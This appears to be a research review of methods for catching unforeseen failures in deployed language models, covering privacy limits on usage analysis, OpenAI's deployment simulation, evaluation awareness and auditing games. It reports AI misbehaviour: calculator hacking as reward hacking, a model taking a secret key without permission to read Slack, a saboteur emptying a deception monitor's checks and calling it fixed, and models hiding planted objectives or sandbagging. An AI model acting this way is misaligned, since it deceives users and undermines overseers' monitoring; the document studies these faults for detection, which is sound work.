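Five of the seven broke a rule that OpenAI had already written down, and a sixth came close. They are better described as unforeseen instances of known faults than as new categories. But a rule as broad as "consider uncertainty" covers so many mistakes that nobody could have used it to predict a macro that wipes out a spreadsheet. Having a written rule also doesn't ensure that anyone tests for breaches of it, as OpenAI learned with sycophancy. A method that finds untested breaches is therefore useful even if it finds no new categories.

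Sheahan replies that a search based on harm to users can also reveal where the rules give little guidance. The conversation about the girl best supports this. The rule that ChatGPT broke protects her, but the judge flagged the conversation because ChatGPT's advice was also hurting the user, who had begun to measure their worth by whether she replied. A developer could reasonably conclude that it needed guidance on that second harm. However, Sheahan does not name a rule that OpenAI wrote or changed because of the method, and by the post's own account, finding the gift-card message was lucky.

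### Why privacy hides rare harms

People tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and marriages, so an analyst who can read every conversation can learn a great deal about individuals. To protect privacy in its research, Anthropic discards any group that has fewer than a minimum number of conversations or accounts. It merges some small groups with others, so a released group may combine unrelated activities. These measures also remove or obscure evidence of harms that only a few people suffer.

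The table shows the effect of an illustrative minimum of 50 conversations. The first row gives the rate at which the disempowerment study found severe potential for distorting users' view of reality.

| How often the harm occurs | Expected cases in 1 million conversations | Sample needed to expect 50 cases | Cost at Clio's 2024 rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,300 | 769 | 65,000 | About $30 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 5 million | About $2,400 |
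| 1 in 10 million | 0.1 | 500 million | About $244,000 |

A large company could afford even the last row, but the 50 cases would also have to end up in the same group and make up enough of it to influence its title. If groups contained 100 conversations on average, as Clio's cost estimate assumes, 500 million conversations would form 5 million groups, too many for an analyst to look through. If the groups were larger, the 50 cases would be too small a share of one to influence its title.

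According to Tamkin and colleagues, Anthropic relaxes these limits when it investigates abuse. It drops the minimum sizes and can trace results to individual accounts, but only a few authorised staff have access. The per-user reports of Sumers and colleagues also rely on restricted access. These exceptions help most when a user is breaking the rules. A person whom Claude is harming usually hasn't broken any, and is more likely to appear in a research study, where the minimum sizes apply. Tamkin and colleagues also warn that Clio, which finds patterns across many conversations, is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse.

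Before publishing the outside researchers' results, Anthropic gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks to try to identify users. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) reports that they identified nobody, but linked one group to a popular open-source project. Anthropic did not count this as a breach of privacy, but it plans to raise the minimum number of users substantially in future studies. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) argue in *CLIOPATRA* that the audit was too narrow and that layered protections like Clio's can still leak private facts.

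A stronger form of protection, *differential privacy*, limits mathematically how much any one conversation can affect the published results. For any possible result,

P(result with the conversation) ≤ e^ε × P(result without it) + δ

Here ε and δ are small numbers that the analyst chooses, and smaller values give more privacy. If ε is 0.1 and δ is negligible, a finding that had a 1% chance of appearing without a particular conversation can have at most about a 1.1% chance with it. A harm that happened only once would be almost impossible to detect in the results, because the guarantee is designed to keep them from revealing any single conversation.

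In *Urania*, Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025) built a system of this kind at Google, with looser settings, and compared it with a simplified copy of Clio on a public collection of chats. The system captured 72% of the copy's topics under the weakest privacy setting but only 8% under the strictest, and the number of groups fell from about 3,700 to 300. Even the first step towards stricter privacy cut the topics captured by 36%, but the number of groups by only 11%. The researchers suspect that certain types of conversation dropped out entirely, but could not tell which. They attribute much of the loss to their grouping algorithm, so a better one might preserve more.

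### What the records leave out

Anthropic's main studies of conversations cover people who use Claude under their own accounts. The 2024 results and the 2026 trial both excluded business customers, so a failure that occurs mainly in hospitals or law firms might not appear in them. But PPC Land reported that a March 2026 Anthropic study of the economy also used traffic from the API, which developers use to build Claude into their own products.

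Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed 998,481 actions by AI agents, such as running code or sending an email. Anthropic had no reliable way to join these actions into complete sessions, so it rated each one separately. A study of separate actions could miss failures like that of OpenAI's long-running model, which got past safeguards that judged one action at a time.

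Anthropic also could not tell whether an agent's actions were real or part of a test. The group of actions with the highest average risk involved backdoors, disguised as ordinary features, for stealing the keys to other software. Anthropic believes that many such actions were tests, so an alarming new pattern in usage records may come from someone's red-teaming exercise.

When people run an open-weight model on their own computers, its developer receives no records. Even a complete conversation shows only part of what happened. In its study of personal guidance, Anthropic could not measure whether Claude had changed anyone's mind or whom they would have asked instead, and it suggested interviewing people afterwards. Someone who receives a manipulative message written by a chatbot may never have used the chatbot, in which case the chatbot's records won't include their reaction.

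### When the judge is wrong

Both methods use language models as judges, and an analyst's wording of a question can mislead them. If a question asks for a criticism of every conversation, Claude will supply one even if the conversation went well, so Anthropic's appendix recommends allowing an answer such as "nothing notable". Anthropic also warns that group titles tend to "assume the worst", partly because the instructions favour clear descriptions of harm. For example, ordinary agreement with a user can be labelled "uncritical sycophancy". The accuracy figures from 2024 do not show how common such errors are, because they cover questions about a conversation's topic, not about Claude's behaviour or the user's feelings.

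Privacy makes these mistakes hard to catch because the researchers cannot read the conversations behind a strange result. In the 2026 trial, they first tried their questions on WildChat, where they could check the answers. Some questions that worked there produced misleading groups on Claude's traffic, which contains less casual and creative use. Anthropic withheld all answers to one of the Oxford group's questions because it strongly suspected the wording had misled the model. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026) also recommends using artificial and public conversations in place of reading private ones, but cautions that a classifier's probability estimates may not stay accurate on real traffic.

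Rare failures make the problem worse. Suppose a judge catches 90% of bad conversations and wrongly flags 5% of good ones. In a test set where half the conversations are bad, about 95% of its flags are correct. In real traffic where 1% are bad, only about 15% of its flags are correct. Somebody then has to separate the real failures from the false alarms, and a human reviewer can do that only by reading people's conversations.

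## Can a new failure be caught by replaying real conversations before release?

A search of usage records finds a failure only after users have encountered it. In June 2026 OpenAI published a method for running a similar search before release, called *deployment simulation*. The company gives a new model real conversations that people had with an older model and examines how the new one replies. People will mostly keep asking for the same things, and one of those ordinary requests may trigger a fault that the older model didn't have.

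### The five steps

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, divide the method into five steps:

1. Engineers draw a random sample of recent conversations with the current model. They cut each one off after one of the user's messages and discard what followed.
2. The new model writes the next reply, in a setting as close as possible to the real product.
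3. An automatic audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that are not yet on the company's list.
4. The engineers add any important finds to the list, settle the instructions that an AI judge will use to recognise each kind, and count. The rate of each kind among the replies is the forecast for the real product.
5. After the release, the same judge measures real conversations with the new model, and the engineers compare the results with the forecasts.

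In a replay, the new model writes only one reply per conversation. Preliminary experiments with several turns did not noticeably improve the estimates. But because the older model wrote all the earlier replies, a replay cannot show a new model leading someone into a delusion over three weeks, as ChatGPT did with Allan Brooks, though it can show how the new model answers someone the older one has already convinced.

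Williams and colleagues tested the method on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. The conversations came from the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which reason before answering. The judge checked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven concern harmful content, such as hate or the reinforcement of delusions, and most of the others concern dishonesty, such as lying about using tools. The sample covers only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It excludes business customers, the API, OpenAI's coding product Codex and any conversation with an attached file.

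### How good were the forecasts?

For GPT-5.4, the researchers *preregistered* their forecasts, meaning they filed them, along with the tests they would apply, before looking at the outcomes. They filed the first set on 6 March 2026, before the release. After the release they made the simulation more realistic, and on 20 April they filed a new set, which contains the main forecasts. No one on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were entirely retrospective.

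Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with two simpler methods. The first was OpenAI's existing "challenging prompts" test, which uses real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave and covers nine of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The second assumed that the rate of each kind of misbehaviour would stay the same as for the previous model.

The simulation did best at predicting the direction of large changes. Where the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, it got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases (92%), compared with 7 of 13 (54%) for the challenging prompts. Three of the prompts' six misses were for extremism, where the prompts produced no failures from any model and so predicted no direction. Nine of the 13 cases were retrospective, and a developer doesn't know before a release which rates will change a lot. When small changes are included, Williams and colleagues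 report 20 correct directions out of 27 for the simulation and 16 for the challenging prompts.

The forecast rates were usually close. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate was 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or about 7. Across 60 forecasts, the correlation with the real rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, where 1 would be perfect. A high correlation is easy to get here because some kinds of misbehaviour are about a hundred times as common as others in every model, so copying the previous model's rates would also produce one. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for copying.

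In the preregistered comparison, the simulation's forecasts scored no better on average than assuming no change, although they were more accurate for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour. They were more accurate in 8 of the 11 cases where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 where it changed less. This is partly reassuring, because a developer mostly needs warning of large changes, but the simulation still missed some of those. For replies that encourage emotional reliance, it forecast a rate of 10.6 per 100,000, slightly below GPT-5.2's rate of 12.6, but the actual rate was 32.1.

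The simulation predicted rates better than the challenging prompts did for six of nine kinds of misbehaviour, a result that would occur by chance about 5% of the time. Williams and colleagues do not treat this as confirmation because they corrected an error in the calculation after seeing the outcomes, although the correction made their own method look worse. The first forecasts, the only ones made before the release, were not significantly better, statistically, than those of either of the other two methods.

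### Calculator hacking

GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, had a new fault. It sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. Users could easily trust such an answer too much, assuming ChatGPT had looked something up.

OpenAI named the fault *calculator hacking* and classes it as *reward hacking*, in which a model finds a way to score well in training without doing what its trainers wanted. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) write in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* that GPT-5.1 had "learned to invoke search superficially". This suggests that the fault came from the training rewards, which gave superficial searches some of the credit meant for real ones.

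When Williams and colleagues used GPT-5.1 to replay older conversations, the automatic audit found calculator hacking. The older conversations did not need to contain this fault, only the kinds of request that trigger it. Calculator hacking was a new form of reward hacking, which was already known, and not a new category of fault. The researchers know of no other significant new misalignment in ChatGPT conversations from these four releases.

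The researchers ran the audit when they already knew about calculator hacking, and that knowledge could have influenced how they set up the search or read its results. OpenAI writes in one place that the simulation "was able to surface calculator hacking before release", but its fuller account and the paper both say that the audit *would have* done so.

Calculator hacking was also easier to find than to forecast. For GPT-5.4, the simulated rate was 1.7 per 100,000 replies and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. GPT-5.2's rate had been 11.0, so the simulation predicted a sharp fall, but the rate roughly tripled. This was the largest forecasting error for any kind of misbehaviour.

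To find the cause of such errors, the researchers had GPT-5.4 reply again to conversations from its own release. The users' requests now matched those the released model had received, so any gap between the simulated and real rates had to come mainly from the simulated setting. That gap accounted for most of the largest errors. With a perfectly realistic setting, the worst estimate would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect the gap arose because the simulation ran the model through different software from the real product's. They have since corrected this.

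### What "none found" meant for GPT-5.4

Another preregistered hypothesis was that no new kind of misalignment would occur in GPT-5.4's ChatGPT conversations at a rate of about 0.003% or more. The audit searched roughly 700,000 real conversations from two weeks soon after the release and found none.

The researchers calculated the threshold from the sample size. A kind of misbehaviour that occurs at the threshold rate should appear about 20 times in 700,000 conversations, with only a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. They allowed for up to ten new kinds, so the chance that at least one appears fewer than ten times is at most 5%. They assumed that the audit would catch every new kind that appeared ten times or more.

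This last assumption matters most, because an audit that overlooks new misbehaviour will also find none. Suppose, as an invented example, that staff put the chance of a new fault above the threshold at 30% before the audit. If the audit is certain to catch such a fault, a clean result reduces the chance to almost zero. If it catches only half of them, the chance is still

(0.30 × 0.5) / (0.30 × 0.5 + 0.70) ≈ 18%

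And if it catches one in ten, the chance is 28%, barely lower than before.

The only evidence of how much the audit catches is a single case, calculator hacking. Williams and colleagues call this limited positive evidence, "based on one relatively prevalent behavior". One success in one attempt is statistically compatible with an audit that catches as few as 5% of new faults. The case was also easy, since calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 had the highest rate of any misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's results. Catching it is little evidence that the audit would catch faults near the threshold, which might appear only 20 times among hundreds of thousands of conversations.

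Searching real conversations after the release only partly checks the search done before it. If both searches rely on similar AI judges, both will miss any fault the judges do not recognise. The researchers also looked only for new kinds of misalignment, not new kinds of harmful content, and they counted a finding as new only if it fitted none of the existing categories. One of these categories, presenting uncertain information as certain, is broad enough to include many unfamiliar faults.

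### Whether the model can tell it is a test

*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, has already influenced the results of tests for misalignment. A replayed conversation should give the model fewer clues that it is being tested, because a real person wrote the user's side.

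Williams and colleagues measured GPT-5.2's awareness of being tested in three ways. They asked a separate copy of the model whether each conversation was a test or real use. An AI judge searched GPT-5.2's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before it answers, for explicit statements that someone was testing its alignment. Another judge looked for *metagaming*, reasoning about how somebody will grade or oversee the model.

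| Measure | Real use | Replayed conversations | Tests for misalignment | Tests of ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another copy classes it as a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | About 100% | 99–100% |
| The reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–27% | 0% |
| The reasoning shows metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 62–76% | 0.8–29% |

The ordinary tests were often recognizable by their format, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called solution.py. When the copy mistook real use for a test, the user was often trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

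All three rates were slightly lower in the replays than in real use. This may be because models often start to suspect a test when a tool returns an error or a file changes unexpectedly, which happens less in a simple replay, according to a reply under the forum version of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. Williams and colleagues note that unexpected tool errors often lead to misalignment, so if the replays had too few such errors, they could hide some failures.

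### Replaying the work of coding agents

A chatbot's reply is mostly text, but a coding agent may take hundreds of actions, such as editing files and sending requests to other computers. Engineers cannot easily recreate everything those actions affected. They also cannot safely let an unreleased model act on live systems, where it could leak or delete data.

To replay sessions that used tools, OpenAI has a second language model simulate the tools. The company tested this on about 120,000 tasks that its staff had given to Codex. The second model could consult the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses and read-only versions of network services. A judge then saw the real session and a simulated one side by side and had to pick the real one. The judge picked the simulated session 11.6% of the time when the second model lacked these resources and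 49.5% of the time when it had them, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that before releasing Astra in September, the company replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks with both Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. In one case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications. Without asking permission, Astra took a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages.

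This simulation was less convincing than the earlier one. Astra's simulated sessions fooled the judge 42.6% of the time. Its reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of the replays, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions. Several models produced those original sessions, so part of the gap may arise because Astra shows such awareness more often in general. In tests by the organisation Apollo Research, Astra showed awareness in 41.1% of samples at one reasoning setting, so replays probably still give fewer clues than purpose-built tests. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model voiced awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags.

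Some of the fall from 73 flags to 34 could also be due to misbehaviour becoming harder to detect. The monitor relies on the chain of thought to identify misbehaviour, and OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than earlier models to write anything incriminating there. Many serious actions, such as deleting data, are visible without the reasoning, but deception is much harder to recognise from actions alone.

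### A public substitute for private records

Only OpenAI can replay ChatGPT's recent conversations. Outsiders can use WildChat, a public set of conversations from people who received free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024 and agreed to have their chats published. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of them with GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 and compared the results with the real rates on ChatGPT.

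Estimates based on WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for estimates based on OpenAI's own recent records. The WildChat estimates correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more often in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. Outsiders usually cannot see a model's chain of thought either. Hiding it from the judge raised the average error for misalignment from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, but this difference could be due to chance.

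The most encouraging result for finding unknown failures is that replaying WildChat prompts also brought out calculator hacking in GPT-5.1, at a rate similar to the one in real use. People wrote these prompts at least 18 months before the model existed, so an outside team with early access could have encountered the fault before the public did. The team would still have needed an audit capable of noticing it.

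WildChat works much less well for failures that involve tools or long tasks. Sheahan and Carroll found errors about 37 times as large for the six kinds of misbehaviour most connected to such work. About two thirds of the conversations in their sample had only one or two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting.

Sheahan and Carroll also tried a more open-ended search that anyone could copy. They put 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies and asked GPT-5.4 to flag anything it considered misaligned, without giving it a list. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented high-stakes situations, and the two rankings put 53 of the 55 pairs of these models in the same order. Sheahan and Carroll are unsure why. WildChat may pick up a general tendency that also appears when the stakes are high, or Petri's scores may mostly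 reflect ordinary faults such as made-up facts. They acknowledge that an OpenAI judge might favour OpenAI's models. Using o3 as the judge hardly changed the ranking, but this does not rule out favouritism because o3 is also an OpenAI model.

### What old conversations do not contain

In OpenAI's experiments, the simulation could not measure behaviour that occurred in fewer than about one in 200,000 messages. On a service that handles 100 million messages a day, a fault at that rate would occur about 500 times a day. A much rarer catastrophic failure would probably not appear in the replay. Williams and colleagues suggest that future versions could oversample risky conversations and then correct for the bias. OpenAI continues to use red teaming and targeted tests for rare dangers.

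Larger samples do not help if people use the new model differently. A new tool, a news event or the start of the school year can change what they ask. Rates of misbehaviour often varied more from week to week for the same model than from one model to the next, though OpenAI was also adjusting the product during those weeks. The researchers sampled from a long period of past use and now think the most recent conversations would have given better forecasts.

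New abilities are harder to account for. Williams and colleagues warn that their results come from a series of fairly similar models, and so do not show that the method would still work after a sudden change in what a model can do. The model that OpenAI paused in 2026 brought such a change, because it could work alone for far longer than its predecessors. Records of those predecessors would have included few tasks that long, and probably few chances to see a model keep looking for a way around its restrictions.

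## How often do searchers find a fault when the answer is known?

People searching a deployed model for faults have no full list of its faults to check their findings against. OpenAI could test its audit of replayed conversations on only one known fault, calculator hacking. Some experimenters instead search data whose correct answers people already know or can easily check. Others plant a fault in a model and see whether people or AI agents who don't know what it is can find it.

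### Paying people to fool a classifier

The earliest of these experiments used classifiers, which usually attach a confidence score to each answer. Researchers in this field call an input an "unknown unknown" when the model is confident and wrong about it. They use the term even if the model's makers had thought of the problem, so *confident error* is a clearer name.

*Beat the Machine* (Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, 2011) tested two classifiers built to detect hate speech and adult content on web pages so that advertisers could avoid them. Random checks are a slow way to find what such a classifier misses, because fewer than one page in 1,000 contains hate speech. If the classifier is right 95% of the time on both kinds of page, 20,000 random pages will include about 20 with hate speech, and it will miss about one of them. It will also raise about 1,000 false alarms.

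The researchers instead paid people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to submit pages that would fool the classifier. At first, workers had to wait up to a few hours to learn whether they had succeeded, so the researchers began showing them the classifier's answer immediately. Many workers then submitted harmless pages that the classifier had wrongly flagged, because these were much easier to find than hate speech it had missed. Others submitted random pages and insisted that the classifier was wrong. In response, the researchers made finding missed hate speech a separate task and changed the bonus to pay more for errors the classifier was more confident about. Workers earned one cent for every five pages, plus a bonus of up to 50 cents for each page that fooled the classifier.

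For comparison, student interns followed the standard procedure of checking pages sampled evenly across the classifier's range of confidence scores. They found classification errors in 9% of the pages checked for hate speech and 16% of those checked for adult content. Among the pages that paid workers submitted, the error rates were 27% and just over 25%. In a quarter of the errors the workers found, the classifier had been 100% confident that an offensive page was harmless, while the interns found mostly near misses.

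These rates somewhat overstate the workers' success, because workers saw the classifier's answer before deciding whether to submit a page, and the pages they tried and dropped are not counted. The difference in the kinds of error found is more convincing. When Attenberg and colleagues trained a new classifier on the workers' finds, it classified them well, which suggests that the errors followed patterns. It did poorly on the interns' finds, and a classifier trained on the interns' finds did poorly on the workers', so the two searches had found different problems.

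Prize contests for chatbots can copy only part of this scheme, because a chatbot's reply usually has no confidence score and judges may disagree about whether it is wrong.

### Letting an algorithm choose where to look

*Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) describes an algorithm that picks the cases to check, so a person only has to supply the correct answer. Because each check costs money, the algorithm is designed to use a fixed number of checks where confident errors are most common.

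One test used 25,000 photos of cats and dogs. The researchers trained a classifier on black dogs and on cats of any other colour, so it could learn to tell them apart by colour alone. A classifier trained this way will confidently label a white dog as a cat. The search algorithm has no access to the training data or to the classifier's inner workings. It has two steps:

1. It takes the photos that the classifier confidently called cats and sorts them into groups that look alike and have similar confidence scores.
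2. It treats each group as a slot machine with an unknown payout, which is why statisticians call this a *bandit algorithm*. After checking one photo from each group, it keeps choosing the group with the highest score:

score = share of checks that found an error + √(2 ln T / n)

Here T is the total number of checks so far and n is the number in that group. The second term is a bonus for groups that the search has hardly examined. Without it, the algorithm might abandon a group after one unlucky check. In this invented example, the algorithm has made 12 checks:

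| Group | Checks | Errors found | Share | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly white dogs | 6 | 4 | 0.67 | 0.91 | 1.58 |
| Mostly white cats | 4 | 0 | 0.00 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Brown animals | 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 1.58 | 2.08 |

The algorithm takes the next photo from the brown animals, although the white dogs have produced more errors. If that photo and the one after it both show cats, the score for brown animals falls to 1.40, below the 1.60 for white dogs, and the algorithm returns to the white dogs.

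The full version also subtracts the cost of each check and gives earlier results less weight as a group runs out of unchecked photos. After six checks in a group of ten photos, four remain, and the first result counts 4/9 as much as the latest.

In the real experiment, the algorithm checked few white cats and soon checked every photo in a small group of white chihuahuas. Lakkaraju and colleagues measured how far each method fell short of the best possible choices. Their algorithm came closer to those choices than checking photos at random or checking the ones the classifier was least sure about. They report similar results on three sets of text. For one, they trained the classifier on reviews of electronics and tested it on reviews of books, a change like those that occur after systems are deployed.

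The method works only if errors cluster and the information used for grouping can reveal the clusters. Otherwise it does no better than a blind search. A company could use the same scoring rule to decide which of Clio's groups of conversations to examine next, but the rule would help little with a fault scattered across many groups.

### Is a tenth white dog worth finding?

The bandit algorithm gets the same reward for finding a tenth misclassified white dog as for finding the first error of a completely different kind. In *A Coverage-Based Utility Model for Identifying Unknown Unknowns*, Bansal and Weld (2018) showed the first five errors that an ideal bandit strategy found in their own version of the cat and dog test, and most were similar tabby cats near a cage. They also objected that the algorithm gets no reward for showing how far a blind spot extends, and that it gets as much for a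 very rare error as for one in a common type of photo.

They proposed rewarding *coverage*, which adds up the following quantity for every input in the test set:

confidence in the prediction × similarity to the nearest confident error found so far

Suppose there are two blind spots, each with ten photos. Photos have a similarity of 0.9 if they are in the same blind spot and 0 if they are not, and the classifier is fully confident about all of them. The first find covers itself fully and each of its nine neighbours at 0.9, for a total of 1 + 9 × 0.9 = 9.1. A second find adds 0.1 if it is in the same blind spot and 9.1 if it is in the other.

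A search designed to increase coverage achieved 24% to 46% more coverage than the bandit on four datasets, which is unsurprising because the bandit was designed for a different goal. A more demanding comparison is with a search given the location of every error in advance. Bansal and Weld's method achieved 61% of that search's coverage on average, and 48% on the photos.

Unlike a count of discoveries, coverage doesn't require anyone to decide where one kind of failure ends and another begins, but it does depend on how the analyst measures similarity. Comparing raw pixels worked for the photos. With a measure based on subject matter, a chatbot's lies about tax and medicine would count as unrelated, even if they had the same cause.

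*A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models* combines the two approaches. Software derives simple rules that approximate the classifier's confident predictions, and paid workers then challenge those rules.

### Hidden behaviour in language models

Language models can go wrong in ways that no set of labelled answers covers, so researchers plant a fault in a model and hide it from the searchers. In a 2025 *auditing game*, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, a form of reward hacking, and to conceal it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four human teams found the objective. In another 2025 game, on sandbagging, searchers who could only send prompts and read replies could not identify the models that were deliberately underperforming.

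Human teams can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, by Bricken and colleagues (2025), therefore tested an AI agent on the game from Marks and colleagues. The agent could chat with the model, analyse data and inspect the model's internal activity. It found the objective in 13% of attempts, and often failed because it fixed on an early idea and stopped looking for others. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the rate to 42%.

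Testing one hidden objective gives little evidence about others, so Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger test. They made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. One version praises the work of Anthropic researchers but treats everyone else normally. Another subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and a third gets far more peppy as a conversation goes on.

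Half the models learned their behaviour from sample conversations, and the other half from 40,000 invented documents that described it. The researchers then trained all the models not to confess to the behaviour, using a milder method for some and a stronger one for others.

The investigator was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. It questioned each model until it had written 25,000 tokens, then made ten guesses about the planted behaviour. An AI judge counted the attempt as a success if any guess was right. The agent made 16 attempts on each model with each set of tools. The table shows some of the results.

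| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Summaries of earlier tests by Petri, Anthropic's testing tool | 30.9% |
| A way to alter the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |
| A helper that wrote many openings for the model's replies | 51.6% |
| A helper that had the model write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| A helper that had the model continue plain text, outside any chat | 58.0% |

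The helpers were other language models that wrote a variety of prompts and returned all the results. Without the helpers, the agent did no better with these three techniques than with ordinary chat, partly because it rarely used the techniques well. In two thirds of the attempts where plain-text continuation was available, the agent never tried it.

Having the model write the user's messages was especially useful for the version that flattered Anthropic researchers. The model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, so the agent compared how the model treated people from different companies. The agent identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 attempts on one version and 14 of 16 on another with this tool, but rarely did with ordinary chat.

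Some tools misled the agent. The honesty tool made models admit to faults they did not have. The agent questioned the models about a third as often when it had Petri's summaries to read, and many of its questions pursued ideas from the summaries. The summaries helped with models that gave in to users who were wrong (41 successes in 64 attempts, compared with 17 with chat alone), but hurt with models that withheld information to protect animals (37 successes, compared with 60 with chat alone).

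The agent also misread good evidence. Petri's summaries clearly described one model's growing enthusiasm, but the agent reported sycophancy. In a real search, an AI judge could likewise mistake a new failure for a familiar one.

The agent's success depended even more on how the researchers planted the fault than on which tools it had. Averaged across all the tools, it succeeded 51.3% of the time on models that had learned from documents, with the milder training against confession, and 22.2% of the time on models that had learned from conversations, with the stronger training. On those harder models, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points.

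The best tool, plain-text continuation, reached 86.6% on the easier group. This figure probably overstates how well it would find natural faults. A model that has learned from documents about its own behaviour may produce similar text when it continues plain text, and most natural faults don't come from such documents.

The scoring was also lenient. A developer who received ten guesses would have to investigate all of them, and at least nine might be wrong. Every model in the test had a planted fault, so the success rates do not measure how often the agent would report a fault in a model that had none. But Haiku 4.5 was far from the strongest model even when the study appeared, and a better investigator would probably find more faults.

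### Three saboteurs among five models

An experiment at Anthropic did include models without the planted fault. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code. Two other versions had no such training. Sam Bowman, who has a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, had two hours to work out which versions had been trained to sabotage.

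Bowman started with the output of an automated tester, Anthropic's internal version of Petri. It had run about 2,100 test conversations with each model, using the same settings as a real audit before release. Bowman identified all five models correctly. Tossing a coin for each model would have a 1 in 32 chance of doing the same. Bowman put the chance of sabotage above 97% for the three saboteurs and below 50% for the other two.

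In one of the conversations, a user asked a saboteur to repair a monitoring program that kept running out of memory. The program checked the output of AI models for signs of deception. The saboteur made the program's checks return empty results and reported that it was fixed.

The automated tester alone would have exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It almost always identified the sabotage in its notes on individual conversations, but left this out of its overall report on the other two. Their average scores also looked much like those of the innocent models. All five models misbehaved in minor ways, which obscured the serious cases. Bowman found the evidence by reading the conversations with the highest scores. Scores for "unprompted bizarre behaviour" were particularly useful. This is encouraging for open-ended searches because that category does not specify a harm.

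Treutlein and colleagues point out that the tester would have succeeded alone if the innocent models had behaved as well as Anthropic's released ones. The sabotaging models also weren't especially stealthy, and they sometimes sabotaged work unrelated to Anthropic, which gave the tester more chances to catch them. Bowman also knew what kind of fault to look for. The result is better evidence for an audit's ability to confirm or dismiss a specific suspicion than for its ability to discover a new danger.

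### Comparing a model with its earlier version

A developer that changes a model can use the old version as a baseline and look for any difference, without a list of harms. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, automated this comparison in four steps:

1. Software sorts a large set of prompts into groups on related subjects, and both versions of the model reply to them.
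2. A language model reads about 20 pairs of replies from one group and proposes a difference between the versions.
3. A second language model tests the proposal on fresh replies. It sees one reply at a time, without knowing which version wrote it, and scores how well the reply fits the description of each version.
4. A statistical test checks whether the scores separate the versions better than chance would.

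Testing many proposals creates a risk of false finds. If the two versions were identical and each of 135 proposals had a 5% chance of passing by luck, about seven would pass. The researchers therefore apply the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a correction that aims to limit false proposals to an average of 5% of those that pass.

To check the method against known answers, Pope and colleagues instructed a small Gemini model to adopt each of 36 personalities in turn and compared it with the same model without the instruction, four times per personality. In all 144 runs, the method produced at least one correct description of the personality, even though it used only prompts about other traits. On average, 65% of the prompt groups led to a correct description.

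This test was easy because an instruction to adopt a personality affects a large share of replies, and a run succeeded if at least one of about 35 proposals was right. The researchers then applied the method to three real changes, for which nobody had written the answers in advance. The table gives the number of proposals that passed, averaged over three runs.

| Change to the model | Prompts about personality and values (135 proposals) | Sentences to complete (50) | Questions about common misconceptions (15) |
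|---|---|---|---|
| Training on another model's written reasoning | 108 | 25 | 13 |
| Editing ten facts | 41 | 37 | 13 |
| Making the model forget Harry Potter | 0 | 10 | About 1 |

As a side effect of the edited facts, the model often drifted into the politics of Belarus, Albania or the Soviet Union, probably because some of the edits concerned places such as Tirana, the Albanian capital. It also became more likely to justify harm or deception. A conventional yes-or-no test of the same personality traits had shown almost no change.

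The model that had forgotten Harry Potter was more likely to leave sentences unfinished or give wrong facts about other subjects. The method found no differences in the model's replies about personality and values, which suggests that the method does not produce false differences just because it is asked for some.

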